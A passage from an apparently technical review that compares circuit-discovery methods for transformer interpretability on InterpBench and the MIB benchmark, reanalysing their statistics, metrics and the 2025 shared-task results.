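| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
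| Node-level Subnetwork Probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edge-level Subnetwork Probing | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

The last column is the Vargha–Delaney effect size, which is the probability that a random one of ACDC's 16 areas is larger than a random one of the other method's 16, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

Several of the published p-values match a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two methods on each model in turn. The paper names the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of areas as unrelated. That test can't have produced these p-values, because with 16 areas on each side, an effect size of 0.54 would give a p-value of about 0.7, not 0.028. Under the signed-rank test, if there were no real difference, each of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of assigning the 16 differences to one method or the other would be equally likely.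 The value for node-level Subnetwork Probing, 0.000427, is 28/65,536 rounded to six decimal places.

The paired test is the better choice here because some models are harder than others for every method. ACDC's tiny advantage over edge-level Subnetwork Probing can be statistically significant in this test because ACDC was often slightly ahead on the same model. Gupta and colleagues tested all ten pairs of methods, so a standard (Bonferroni) correction lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.005. ACDC's advantages over EAP and node-level Subnetwork Probing remain significant after this correction, but its advantage over edge-level Subnetwork Probing does not.

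Much of the second advantage seems to come from selecting edges rather than nodes. When Subnetwork Probing masks edges instead of nodes, ACDC's effect size falls from 0.74 to 0.54. Edge-level scoring penalises the node version for every extra edge between the nodes it keeps.

The comparison of EAP-IG with ACDC on 16 models gave a p-value of 0.099, so any difference was too small or too inconsistent to detect. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a comparison on so few models can't establish that, and the effect size slightly favours ACDC. However, every method except EAP beat ACDC on the model that checks whether a word's length is odd or even.

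### Very small gradients

EAP's weak result is surprising because it had a larger average ROC area than ACDC on the hand-traced circuits that Syed and colleagues used. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models. They suggest that training to 100% accuracy on every kind of swap may have caused this, and that the small gradients could explain why EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which both rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC.

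Small gradients don't lower the ROC area by themselves, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the ranking of the edges unchanged. The area can fall only if some gradients shrink more than others, or if numerical errors become large relative to the gradients. On classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues used EAP with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is close to zero when a model is confident and correct. The gradient at such a point poorly predicts the effect of changing the signal an edge carries.

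EAP-IG also uses gradients but did well. It averages them over blends of the original and corrupted inputs, and somewhere between the two the model must stop being confident in the original answer. The gradients there should be larger and more informative. If this explanation is right, EAP's failure on InterpBench is evidence about confident models in general, and EAP may do better on a language model that is less confident.

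### One model in a public benchmark

Mueller and colleagues trained MIB's known-circuit model, a six-layer transformer with four heads per layer, on their own IOI data, using the simplified IOI circuit and the three InterpBench losses. Training took 70 hours on one H100. The results for all the methods come from this one model.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
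| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

The best method blends the original and counterfactual activations one layer at a time, whereas the usual EAP-IG blends only the input embeddings. Information flow routes score an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, without using ablation.

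Random scores should average 0.5, so the 0.44 gives a rough idea of the noise. With a reference of about 20 edges, a single random ranking would score at least 0.06 away from 0.5 about a third of the time, according to the formula for random rankings. If the 0.44 is an average of three rankings, as the benchmark's random faithfulness scores are, the individual rankings were probably further from 0.5. Part of the shortfall could also be systematic, because drawing an ROC curve from a few circuits with pessimistic steps lowers a random method's score.

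Apart from random scores, the table has ten entries, seven of which fall between 0.71 and 0.81. The order of these seven could easily change with another training seed or a different assignment of heads. Plain EAP scores slightly above the usual EAP-IG here, although EAP-IG was clearly better across the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues tested (p = 0.0006). The table still gives good reason to think that these seven are better than chance on this model.

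Exact edge patching scores too low for noise of this size to explain. It measures the true effect of ablating each edge, which EAP only estimates, yet it ranks a reference edge above a non-reference edge in just 28% of pairs. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They used fewer examples because the method is slow, and testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when several are ablated together.

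Neither reason is fully convincing. A small sample adds noise, which would usually pull the area towards 0.5, not far below it. EAP also scores each edge separately, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, yet it reaches 0.73 with the same kind of ablation. An area well below 0.5 means the method has found a real pattern but ranks the edges the wrong way round. This could happen with a signed ranking if many of the circuit's edges had negative scores. Reversing the order would give 0.72, about the same as EAP.

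ACDC also ablates edges instead of estimating their effects, and it was among the best methods on the 16 models. But ACDC keeps removed edges ablated while it tests the rest, so it can detect when one edge had been compensating for another. That would fit the explanation about combined effects, but Mueller and colleagues did not run ACDC on their model.

### Counting wrong and missing edges

In June 2026, Yin and colleagues published structural Hamming distances, which score the circuits themselves, whereas an ROC area scores a ranking of edges. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses no ablation. It records the activations of all components on many inputs and uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The connections with nonzero coefficients form the circuit.

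Across 17 models, the linear version took 16 seconds per model on average, compared with 49 for EAP-IG, and made a similar number of errors. The table gives averages for the 16 main models, without IOI. Its last column gives the scores for a method that returns no edges.

| | EAP | EAP-IG | CircuitLasso, linear | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing edges | 2.23 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 3.31 |
| Wrong edges | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0 |
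| Structural Hamming distance | 3.08 | 2.19 | 2.34 | 3.31 |
| Precision | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.71 | – |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |

EAP scores only slightly better than an empty circuit on structural Hamming distance. Most of the errors are missing edges, and each of the three methods finds less than half of the reference edges on average.

The reference circuits have between two and eight edges, and nine of the 16 have only two. On all nine, EAP-IG returned one of the two edges and nothing else. Most of these nine circuits seem to consist of a single component with one edge in and one edge out. If so, the edge that EAP-IG returned can't carry a signal from the input to the output by itself. Yin and colleagues argue that adding wrong edges is generally worse than missing right ones, but in circuits this small, one missing edge can stop the whole circuit from working.

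This error could have left an area score unchanged. If EAP-IG had ranked the missing edge second on each of the nine models, both AUROC and average precision would be a perfect 1, and the only fault would be too strict a threshold. If the missing edge was far down the list, a threshold loose enough to include it would also have let in many wrong edges. Structural Hamming distance is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the rank of the missing edge as well as the circuit.

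The averages also hide complete failures. One model classifies a series of numbers as rising, falling or constant, and its reference circuit has three edges. EAP, EAP-IG and linear CircuitLasso each missed all three and returned two wrong edges. Because three different methods made the same number of errors of each kind, the reference circuit is worth rechecking.

Yin and colleagues' averages with and without the IOI model imply that EAP made about 12 errors on IOI and EAP-IG about 16. EAP-IG's overall lead therefore comes from the small programs, and it did worse on IOI, the one task taken from research on real language models.

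References this small also make ROC areas coarse. With two reference edges, the AUROC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of at least 0.20, so the area for any one of these nine models is nearly meaningless by itself. Comparing methods across all 16 models reduces this problem, which is another reason to give the tests by Gupta and colleagues more weight than the single column in MIB.

### How well the circuits are known

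InterpBench's training swaps the outputs of whole heads and MLPs, never the signal on a single edge. It can therefore establish which components matter, but it doesn't test the connections between them, which are copied from the compiled program. If the program sends information from A to B and from B to C, the trained transformer could also send some of it directly from A to C, and swapping A's whole output wouldn't reveal which route the information took.

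The labels are ambiguous even within a head, because training doesn't control whether its queries, keys or values carry the information. The discovery methods treat these separately, so Gupta and colleagues merge them before scoring. If a method returns only a head's queries, they count the whole head.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* directly tests the edge labels. InterpBench's own software runs a circuit by keeping whole nodes, so each node in the circuit can send its output along all its outgoing connections. When the study kept only the listed edges in software that ablates edges, the circuit could lose some of those contributions. The study therefore kept every outgoing connection of each circuit node, and checked on ten models that the outputs then matched.

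This made the circuits much larger. The reference for one task grew from 30 edges to 587, and the one for reversing a sequence grew from 14 to 177. Many of the added edges may carry nothing useful, because the procedure keeps all outgoing connections without testing each one. The true edge circuit presumably lies between the two versions. But scoring against the listed edges counts any returned edge that is only in the larger version as an error, whether or not the model uses it.

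All ten models are later additions to InterpBench, so these numbers don't measure how badly the labels fail on the 16 main models. The study left out the IOI model because its conversion was unresolved. The omission is unfortunate because the AUROC results in MIB come from another model trained with the same simplified circuit.

Zero ablation exposes a different weakness. When Gupta and colleagues replaced single components with zeros, some components outside the known circuit affected the model's answers. The effect was largest in a model that computes the share of opening brackets so far minus the share of closing ones. Zeroing the median component outside that model's circuit changed 75% of its answers, and zeroing at least one such component changed all of them.

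Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The two tests could disagree because the strictness loss allows a spare component to add a constant to the output. Swapping the constant for itself changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes it. Whether a constant contribution belongs in the circuit is a matter of definition, as it is for the edges that carry only token positions in the compiled models.

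When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the spare components with their means at once, accuracy fell to zero on the running share of x's and to 53% on the bracket task, and ranged from 63% to 100% on the classification tasks. Replacing a constant with its mean changes nothing, so at least some of the spare components must carry something that varies between inputs or token positions. Each one has little effect alone, which is all that the original strictness loss required.

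Accuracy falls to zero partly because an answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.05 of the original output. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy rises to 84%, but the correct answer on this task is a fraction between 0 and 1, so 0.25 is a quarter of the whole range.

The built-in circuits are therefore known to be correct only under a particular intervention. Tracr's references are correct under zero ablation, and InterpBench's components are correct when they are replaced one at a time with their values from another input. These circuits are still better references than hand-traced ones, because their creators chose the main components in advance and trained the model to depend on them. They support conclusions about components more strongly than about edges, although most published scores are for edges.

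The strictness loss may also make some of the grading easier. Gupta and colleagues expect it to make spare components constant across a task's inputs. Where that happens, any method that compares two inputs can easily classify the edges leaving those components as negatives. Ordinary language model training does not push irrelevant components to be constant in this way.

All of these models are tiny and perform only one algorithm each, whereas a real language model performs many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results on InterpBench may not carry over to larger models. They argue that it is still a minimum test, because a method that can't recover the circuit of a small, single-task model won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art one.

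That argument holds if whatever makes a method fail on the small models is also present in large ones. Backup behaviour and interactions between edges probably occur in large models too, but the very small gradients may not, since they seem to come from training each small model until it makes no mistakes. EAP fails this minimum test but did well on the hand-traced circuits in GPT-2 Small.

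## Faithfulness curves in a public benchmark and competition

Nobody has a complete reference circuit for a language model with billions of parameters, so researchers compare discovery methods on such models by faithfulness. They had informally compared methods this way on small models for two years before a benchmark standardised the practice.

### Early plots of divergence against size

Conmy and colleagues compared circuits on induction, the task of continuing a sequence that has appeared before. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley". They plotted each circuit's KL divergence from the full model, on held-out prompts, against its number of edges, rather than grading the edges themselves. A circuit beats another if it has fewer edges and a lower divergence. With zero ablation, ACDC did slightly better than Subnetwork Probing and HISP, producing every circuit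 on the Pareto frontier with at least 20 edges.

They also ran the methods on "reset" networks, which have no circuit to find, as a control. All the methods reached much lower divergences on the trained network, which is reassuring. But with zero ablation, Subnetwork Probing and HISP could also lower the divergence on the reset network, so the search itself can account for part of a good curve.

Bhaskar and colleagues plotted similar curves for Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 Small, with separate prompts for training, validation and testing. On IOI prompts from a single template, and on a task about choosing "he" or "she", the methods performed similarly except on the smallest circuits. Edge Pruning was clearly better on greater-than and on IOI with 30 templates. Its IOI circuit with 1.2% of the edges (about 390) was as faithful as ACDC's with 3.2% (about 1,040). Edge ROC curves can't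 support this comparison of faithfulness because computing them doesn't involve running the circuits.

The same experiments showed how much each method improves with more data. The table gives the KL divergence of IOI circuits with about 3.4% of the edges and the running time on one H100 GPU.

| | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | – |
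| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

For comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues put the divergence of a random choice between the two names at 0.69. By that standard, both ACDC and EAP failed at this size.

Measuring faithfulness doesn't require a reference circuit, which also made it possible to test a much larger model. In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning found a circuit for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True" that uses 1,041 of 3.87 million edges. Its accuracy was 79.25%, against 82% for the full model. However, it gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the prompts, so it must have correctly answered some prompts that the model got wrong.

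### The circuit track of MIB

These plots used different prompts, ablations and measures, so results from one paper couldn't be set beside those from another. Mueller and colleagues fixed all three in MIB. Arad and colleagues describe its four tasks:

- IOI.
- Addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt (MCQA).
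- Grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), divided into an easy and a challenge set.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5B parameters), Gemma-2 (2B) and Llama-3.1 (8B). The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly. That leaves 11 model-task combinations, counting addition and subtraction as one task. GPT-2 Small appears only on IOI.

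Each prompt is paired with a fixed counterfactual. Researchers find circuits on a training set and tune their methods on a validation set. They can test on a public set as often as they like, or submit to a private one they never see. For the private test, a team uploads either edge scores or nine finished circuits.

Each IOI test set has 1,000 prompts, but MCQA has only 50 per test set and 110 for training. A difference of a few hundredths between two methods on MCQA could easily be due to chance.

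### What the baselines scored

The table gives results for six of the 11 combinations. Each cell lists CMD first (0 is best) and CPR second (higher is better). A dash marks a score that Arad and colleagues don't list.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Gemma | MCQA, Qwen | MCQA, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.80 |
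| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.06 / 1.29 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.03 / 2.07 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
| Exact edge patching | – / 2.30 | – / 1.21 | – | – / 0.85 | – | – |
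| Node attribution patching (NAP) | – / 0.28 | – / 0.30 | – / 0.30 | – / 0.38 | – / 1.69 | – / 0.26 |
| NAP with integrated gradients | – / 0.76 | – / 0.29 | – / 1.52 | – / 0.77 | – / 1.87 | – / 0.26 |

Random edges have a CMD of about 0.7 and a CPR of about 0.3. The usual EAP-IG, which blends inputs, has a CMD of 0.08 or less on eight of the 11 combinations. The three exceptions are all Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice tasks.

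Plain EAP's low CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2's IOI task could be compatible with the large divergence of 3.47 that Bhaskar and colleagues measured, even without the differences in prompts and measures. A method whose circuits have zero faithfulness up to 2% of the edges and full faithfulness from 5% onwards has a CMD of 0.034, and Bhaskar and colleagues tested EAP at 3.4% of the edges, between those two sizes.

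EAP does worse on CMD with mean ablation than with counterfactual ablation on every combination in the table. This comparison somewhat favors counterfactual ablation, because the benchmark uses it to test all circuits.

Exact edge patching has the highest CPR of any baseline on GPT-2's IOI task, although it ranked most edge pairs in the wrong order on the benchmark's known-circuit model. It scores lower than EAP-IG on both Qwen tasks. Uniform Gradient Sampling, the benchmark's learned mask, scores 0.97 on GPT-2's IOI task, far below exact edge patching.

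The node-level methods vary the most. NAP with integrated gradients scores near random for Qwen on IOI and for Llama on ARC, but its CPR of 1.87 for Llama on MCQA is the highest in the column. Late nodes add little to a circuit's measured size, so node circuits may do well where the strongest contributions come late in the model, though nobody has tested this explanation on these results.

### Where the two areas disagree

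How the two versions of EAP-IG compare depends heavily on the choice of area. They are about equal by CMD, with blending activations giving the lower CMD on four combinations, blending inputs on three, and ties on the other four. Blending inputs is clearly better by CPR, winning on nine combinations, tying on one and losing on one.

On Llama's ARC challenge task, plain EAP has a better CMD than the usual EAP-IG (0.18 against 0.22) but a worse CPR (0.82 against 0.98). For Gemma on IOI, the usual EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits below full size must have a weighted average f of about 4. Yet the method's CMD on the same task is 0.04, which is nearly perfect.

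One family of circuits couldn't produce both numbers. The area between a curve and the line at 1 is at least as large as the difference between the curve's own area and 1, so within a single family

|1 − CPR| ≤ CMD

Here the left side is 2.20 and the right side is 0.04. EAP-IG clearly violates this inequality on seven of the 11 combinations. This is possible because the benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so it computes the two metrics on different sets of circuits.

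The inequality also shows that some CPR results are a poor measure of the edge scores. Plain EAP has a CPR of 0.26 for Qwen on IOI, about what random edges would get, but its CMD is 0.15, so the circuits built from the absolute scores must have an area of at least 0.85. Those circuits contained most of what the model needs, and ranking by sign left it out, presumably because some essential edges had negative scores. On Llama's arithmetic task, the same method has a CPR of 0.55 and a CMD of 0.01, so its absolute ranking would have had a CPR of at least 0.99. In these cases, ranking by sign lowered CPR by up to two-thirds, although it is meant to raise it.

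### The leaderboard's average

The public leaderboard, which mib-bench hosts on Hugging Face, also ranks methods by an average over tasks. Before averaging, it passes each score through a sigmoid:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid turns a perfect CMD of 0 into 0.50 and a random method's 0.75 into 0.68, so scores between perfect and random span only 0.18. Its slope near zero is a quarter, so a CMD of 0.03 becomes 0.507 and a CMD of 0.08 becomes 0.520. The sigmoid is almost straight over this range, so the order of the methods rarely changes. But a reader who sees 0.51 on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1 could mistake an excellent method for a mediocre one.

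The transformation makes more sense for a score with no upper limit, such as CPR. It would turn CPRs of 1, 2 and 3.2 into 0.73, 0.88 and 0.96, so one task with an enormous overshoot couldn't dominate the average. It would still reward overshoot. Raising a CPR from 1 to 2 would add 0.15, nearly as much as the 0.17 added by raising it from 0.25, the typical random score, to 1.

### The 2025 competition

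The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a shared task in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, because Nikankin and colleagues' entry did especially well on CMD and an ensemble from Munich had the highest CPR.

That conclusion needs correcting because Arad and colleagues present their tables as private-test results but use public-test figures for EAP-IG. *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, by the Munich team (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lists both the public-test and private-test scores for EAP-IG. The table below uses its private-test figures for EAP-IG, so that every row comes from the same prompts. It covers the three combinations that every team had to enter, again with CMD first and CPR second.

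| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (baseline) | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Munich: average of three EAP variants | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Munich: Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Munich: average of all four | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
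| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – / 0.45 |

On these combinations, no entry improved CMD by more than 0.01, and Nikankin and colleagues' entry didn't beat EAP-IG on either area. The clear gains are in CPR, and most come from Munich. Isolating Path Effects, by Brunello and colleagues, scores whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. It did well on GPT-2 but very badly on Qwen.

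### Choosing edges differently

Nikankin and colleagues tried three changes to how circuits are built from EAP-IG scores. They kept the scores the same, so any gain or loss comes mainly from selection.

One is the ratio rule, which guarantees a minimum share of positive edges in the circuits built for CMD.

Bootstrapping deals with edges whose scores change sign between samples. Nikankin and colleagues drew ten resamples of the training data, each with replacement, and scored every edge on each. They kept an edge only if the interval

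μ ± 1.96 · s / √10

lay entirely on one side of a threshold, where μ is the edge's mean score and s is the standard deviation over the ten resamples. This filter is more lenient than it looks. The spread between resamples already measures the uncertainty of the score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. With a threshold near zero, an edge would pass if its mean were 0.62 standard deviations from zero, although such an edge would have the opposite sign in about a quarter of resamples.

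Even so, bootstrapping raised CPR on all six combinations they tried, for instance from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 on IOI. It also made CMD worse on four of the six, including Qwen on IOI, where CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28. These are validation scores from the team's own runs. Filtering out edges with uncertain signs suits CPR, which rewards leaving out harmful edges. But an edge can matter a lot and still have an unstable sign, so removing it can worsen CMD, which rewards resembling the model.

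Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges may have made this team's circuits behave more like the whole model. The validation results mostly suggest the opposite, and Nikankin and colleagues use bootstrapping only for CPR in their own paper.

The last change replaces the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the best possible selection instead of adding one edge at a time. Let x(*e*) be 1 if edge *e* is in the circuit and 0 if not, and let a(*e*) be its score. The program then maximises

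Σ a(*e*) · x(*e*)

while keeping at most *k* edges. Further constraints require every node in the circuit to have at least one edge coming in and one going out, apart from the input and output nodes. A greedy search can overlook a strong edge that lies behind a weak one, and integer programming can't.

It found circuits with much higher total scores, but these were hardly more faithful. By itself, it improved CMD on three of the six combinations and CPR on two. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the EAP-IG scores don't fully capture the edges' true importance. The objective may also be part of the problem, because adding up edge scores assumes that each edge contributes the same amount whatever else is in the circuit. If edges depend on each other, that assumption is false for any set of single-edge scores.

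For the public test, the team combined integer programming with the ratio rule for CMD, and with bootstrapping for CPR. Each combination improved four of the six results. But the average CMD worsened slightly, from 0.075 to 0.077, and the average CPR rose by only about 1%. Better selection therefore helps little here, at least with these edge scores.

### Combining edge scores

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues changed the scores instead. Their simplest entry averages the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. It needed almost no tuning, so it is the cleanest test in the competition of whether better scores help. Its average CPR on the private test was 1.59, the same as EAP-IG's, because gains on IOI offset a large loss on MCQA.

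Another entry starts Edge Pruning from the EAP-IG scores and trains the mask for 1,000 steps. Since a mask has no negative values, the team restored the signs afterwards, either copying them from EAP-IG or computing a gradient with respect to the mask. The average CPR rose to 1.75. Adding these scores to the other three gave the winning average of 1.83.

It is harder to say how much of this gain comes from better scores. The team chose the settings for Edge Pruning, including the way of restoring signs, by minimising CMD − CPR on the validation prompts. This would be a sensible objective if both metrics came from the same circuits. When faithfulness f is below 1, the difference |1 − f| − f equals 1 − 2f, so it rewards a circuit for getting closer to the model. Above 1, the difference is always −1, so further overshoot doesn't improve it. But CMD comes from the absolute circuits and CPR from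 the signed ones, so overshoot in the signed circuits raises CPR without raising CMD.

The winning scores fit this description. On GPT-2's IOI task, at least 1.43 of the CPR of 2.43 must come from the area above the line at 1, and CMD was no better than the baseline's. The ensemble is better than the baseline at finding edges that raise the logit difference. Its scores are not evidence that it describes more accurately how GPT-2 does the task, although the baseline's CMD of 0.02 left almost no room for improvement.

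### Results from 2026

Papers have kept using MIB since the competition, but their numbers don't always agree. For example, *Circuit Fingerprints* (February 2026) gives EAP-IG a CPR of 0.97 for GPT-2 on IOI. The benchmark's figure is 1.85, and Nikankin and colleagues got 2.49 when they ran it themselves. All three report a CMD of 0.03.

*Circuit Fingerprints* probably has the lowest figure because it ranked edges by absolute score throughout. Its CPR and CMD add up to 1.00 for both baselines on both GPT-2 tasks, as happens when the same circuits supply both areas and none of them outperforms the model. The gap between 1.85 and 2.49 is harder to explain, and for Gemma on IOI it is even wider (3.20 against 5.62). CMD isn't always stable either. For Qwen on MCQA, the benchmark reports 0.08 and Nikankin and colleagues report 0.18. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues also failed to reproduce the baselines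 exactly. These gaps are larger than most of the competition's improvements, so a new method needs a baseline run with the same code, not one copied from an older table.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) nearly isolates the effect of better scores by replacing the gradient in the attribution methods with RelP, a different backward rule, and keeping all the benchmark's other settings. On Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two, averaged over three random seeds. The baselines came from the original MIB paper and were already at 0.01 or below on IOI and arithmetic, so a gain could be visible only on the multiple-choice and science questions.

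*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) separates overshoot from the rest of each method's CPR by splitting it into the area below the line at 1 and the area above it, using circuits made of whole nodes. A rival method, MAttr, had the higher CPR on MIB, but most of its lead came from the area above the line. On the paper's own tasks, MAttr had both the highest CPR and the worst CMD of the methods compared. Reporting the two areas separately requires no extra experiments, since both can be computed from the same curve, and it would have settled much of the uncertainty about the Munich ensemble.

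CMD is meant to check whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, but the benchmark favours tasks on which the models make few errors. On subtraction, for example, Llama is wrong on only 56 of the 1,000 public test prompts, so a circuit could fail to reproduce all of those mistakes and still have a low CMD. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates the prompts a model gets right from those it gets wrong, and adds model-task pairs below MIB's 75% cut-off, such as Gemma on the ARC challenge set.

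## Experiments that apply both kinds of score to the same circuits

A benchmark that measures only faithfulness can't show whether a faithful circuit has the right edges. Two toy graphs show how far faithfulness and edge accuracy can diverge.

Suppose a signal passes along a chain of three edges, from the input to A, from A to B, and from B to the output. A method that returns only the first and last edges has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. But B receives only a substitute signal, so the circuit behaves like the empty circuit and its faithfulness f is 0. In a longer chain with one missing edge, recall could be close to 1 while f is still 0.

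Now suppose the signal can reach the output through A or B, and either path alone is enough. The reference contains all four edges. A method that returns only the path through A has a recall of 1/2, but f is 1. With ten such paths, returning one gives a recall of 0.1 and the same f.

Neither score therefore bounds the other. Precision is no better a guide to faithfulness. A single edge of the chain has a precision of 1 and an f of 0, while the whole chain plus 97 idle edges has a precision of 0.03 and an f of 1. Any method that ablates one edge at a time also fails when two paths are redundant, because the intact path still carries the signal and all four edges score zero.

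Papers don't always distinguish edge recovery from faithfulness. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses the area under the edge ROC curve as a measure of faithfulness.

### Overlap and faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared the two kinds of score directly in GPT-2 Small. They scored edges with EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge patching, then built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, going up to 2,000 if none of the smaller circuits was faithful. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges and an f of at least 0.85.

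| Task | Example prompt and answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | The usual two-name sentence | EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6; exact patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | EAP and EAP-IG pass 0.8 but trail exact patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | The usual sentence about a war's start and end years | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
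| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 by 2,000 edges; EAP gets halfway |

One of several overlap comparisons used hand-traced circuits as the reference. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the IOI reference's nodes had a faithfulness (f) of 0, while the equivalent circuit for greater-than had an f of 0.51. The IOI circuit's logit difference was about 0.03, compared with 3.80 for the full model, so it gave the two names almost equal logits.

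This is strong evidence against node overlap but weaker evidence against edge overlap, because a circuit can contain the right heads without the connections between them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's nodes, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy on a copying task by up to 85 percentage points. Node overlap also separates tasks poorly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that in the Gemma-2 models, EAP-IG's component-level circuits for any two tasks had a Jaccard overlap (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit) of 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical.

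When Hanna and colleagues compared edges with the hand-traced reference circuits, overlap and faithfulness mostly led to the same conclusions. EAP and EAP-IG had similar edge precision, recall and faithfulness on IOI. EAP-IG had better overlap and faithfulness on greater-than.

Subject–verb agreement is the best example of edge overlap failing to track faithfulness. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with the circuit from exact edge patching, in both nodes and edges. Yet EAP's circuit was very unfaithful, while the EAP-IG and exact-patching circuits did well. Hanna and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to one missing edge, from the input embedding to the first MLP, which makes it an example of the broken chain in a real model.

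Agreement over the whole ranking was misleading too. EAP's ranking of all 32,491 edges correlated better with the ranking from exact patching than EAP-IG's did. EAP-IG's ranking agreed more closely only on roughly the top 50 edges. Most of the edges hardly matter, so a method can order them well and still miss one that the circuit depends on.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether overlap predicts whether a circuit for one task will work on another. They added two variants of greater-than and a country–capital task, making nine tasks. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with an f of at least 0.85, measured its overlap with the other circuits, and ran it on the other tasks.

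Faithfulness across tasks correlated strongly with overlap, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Much of this correlation comes from circuits with almost nothing in common, which rarely work on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap was less informative about faithfulness. The hypernymy and capital–country circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached an f of 0.61 on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy.

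No symmetric measure of overlap can predict both results. Hanna and colleagues tried recall, which can differ by direction. Recall reflected the wide coverage of the large hypernymy circuit but overestimated how well other pairs would transfer.

Later work has followed the advice to report both overlap and faithfulness. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) finds that the two measures broadly agree across five models. This is one of the easy cases, where circuits for arithmetic and grammar overlap little and have low faithfulness on each other's tasks.

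### Six methods on the indirect-object task

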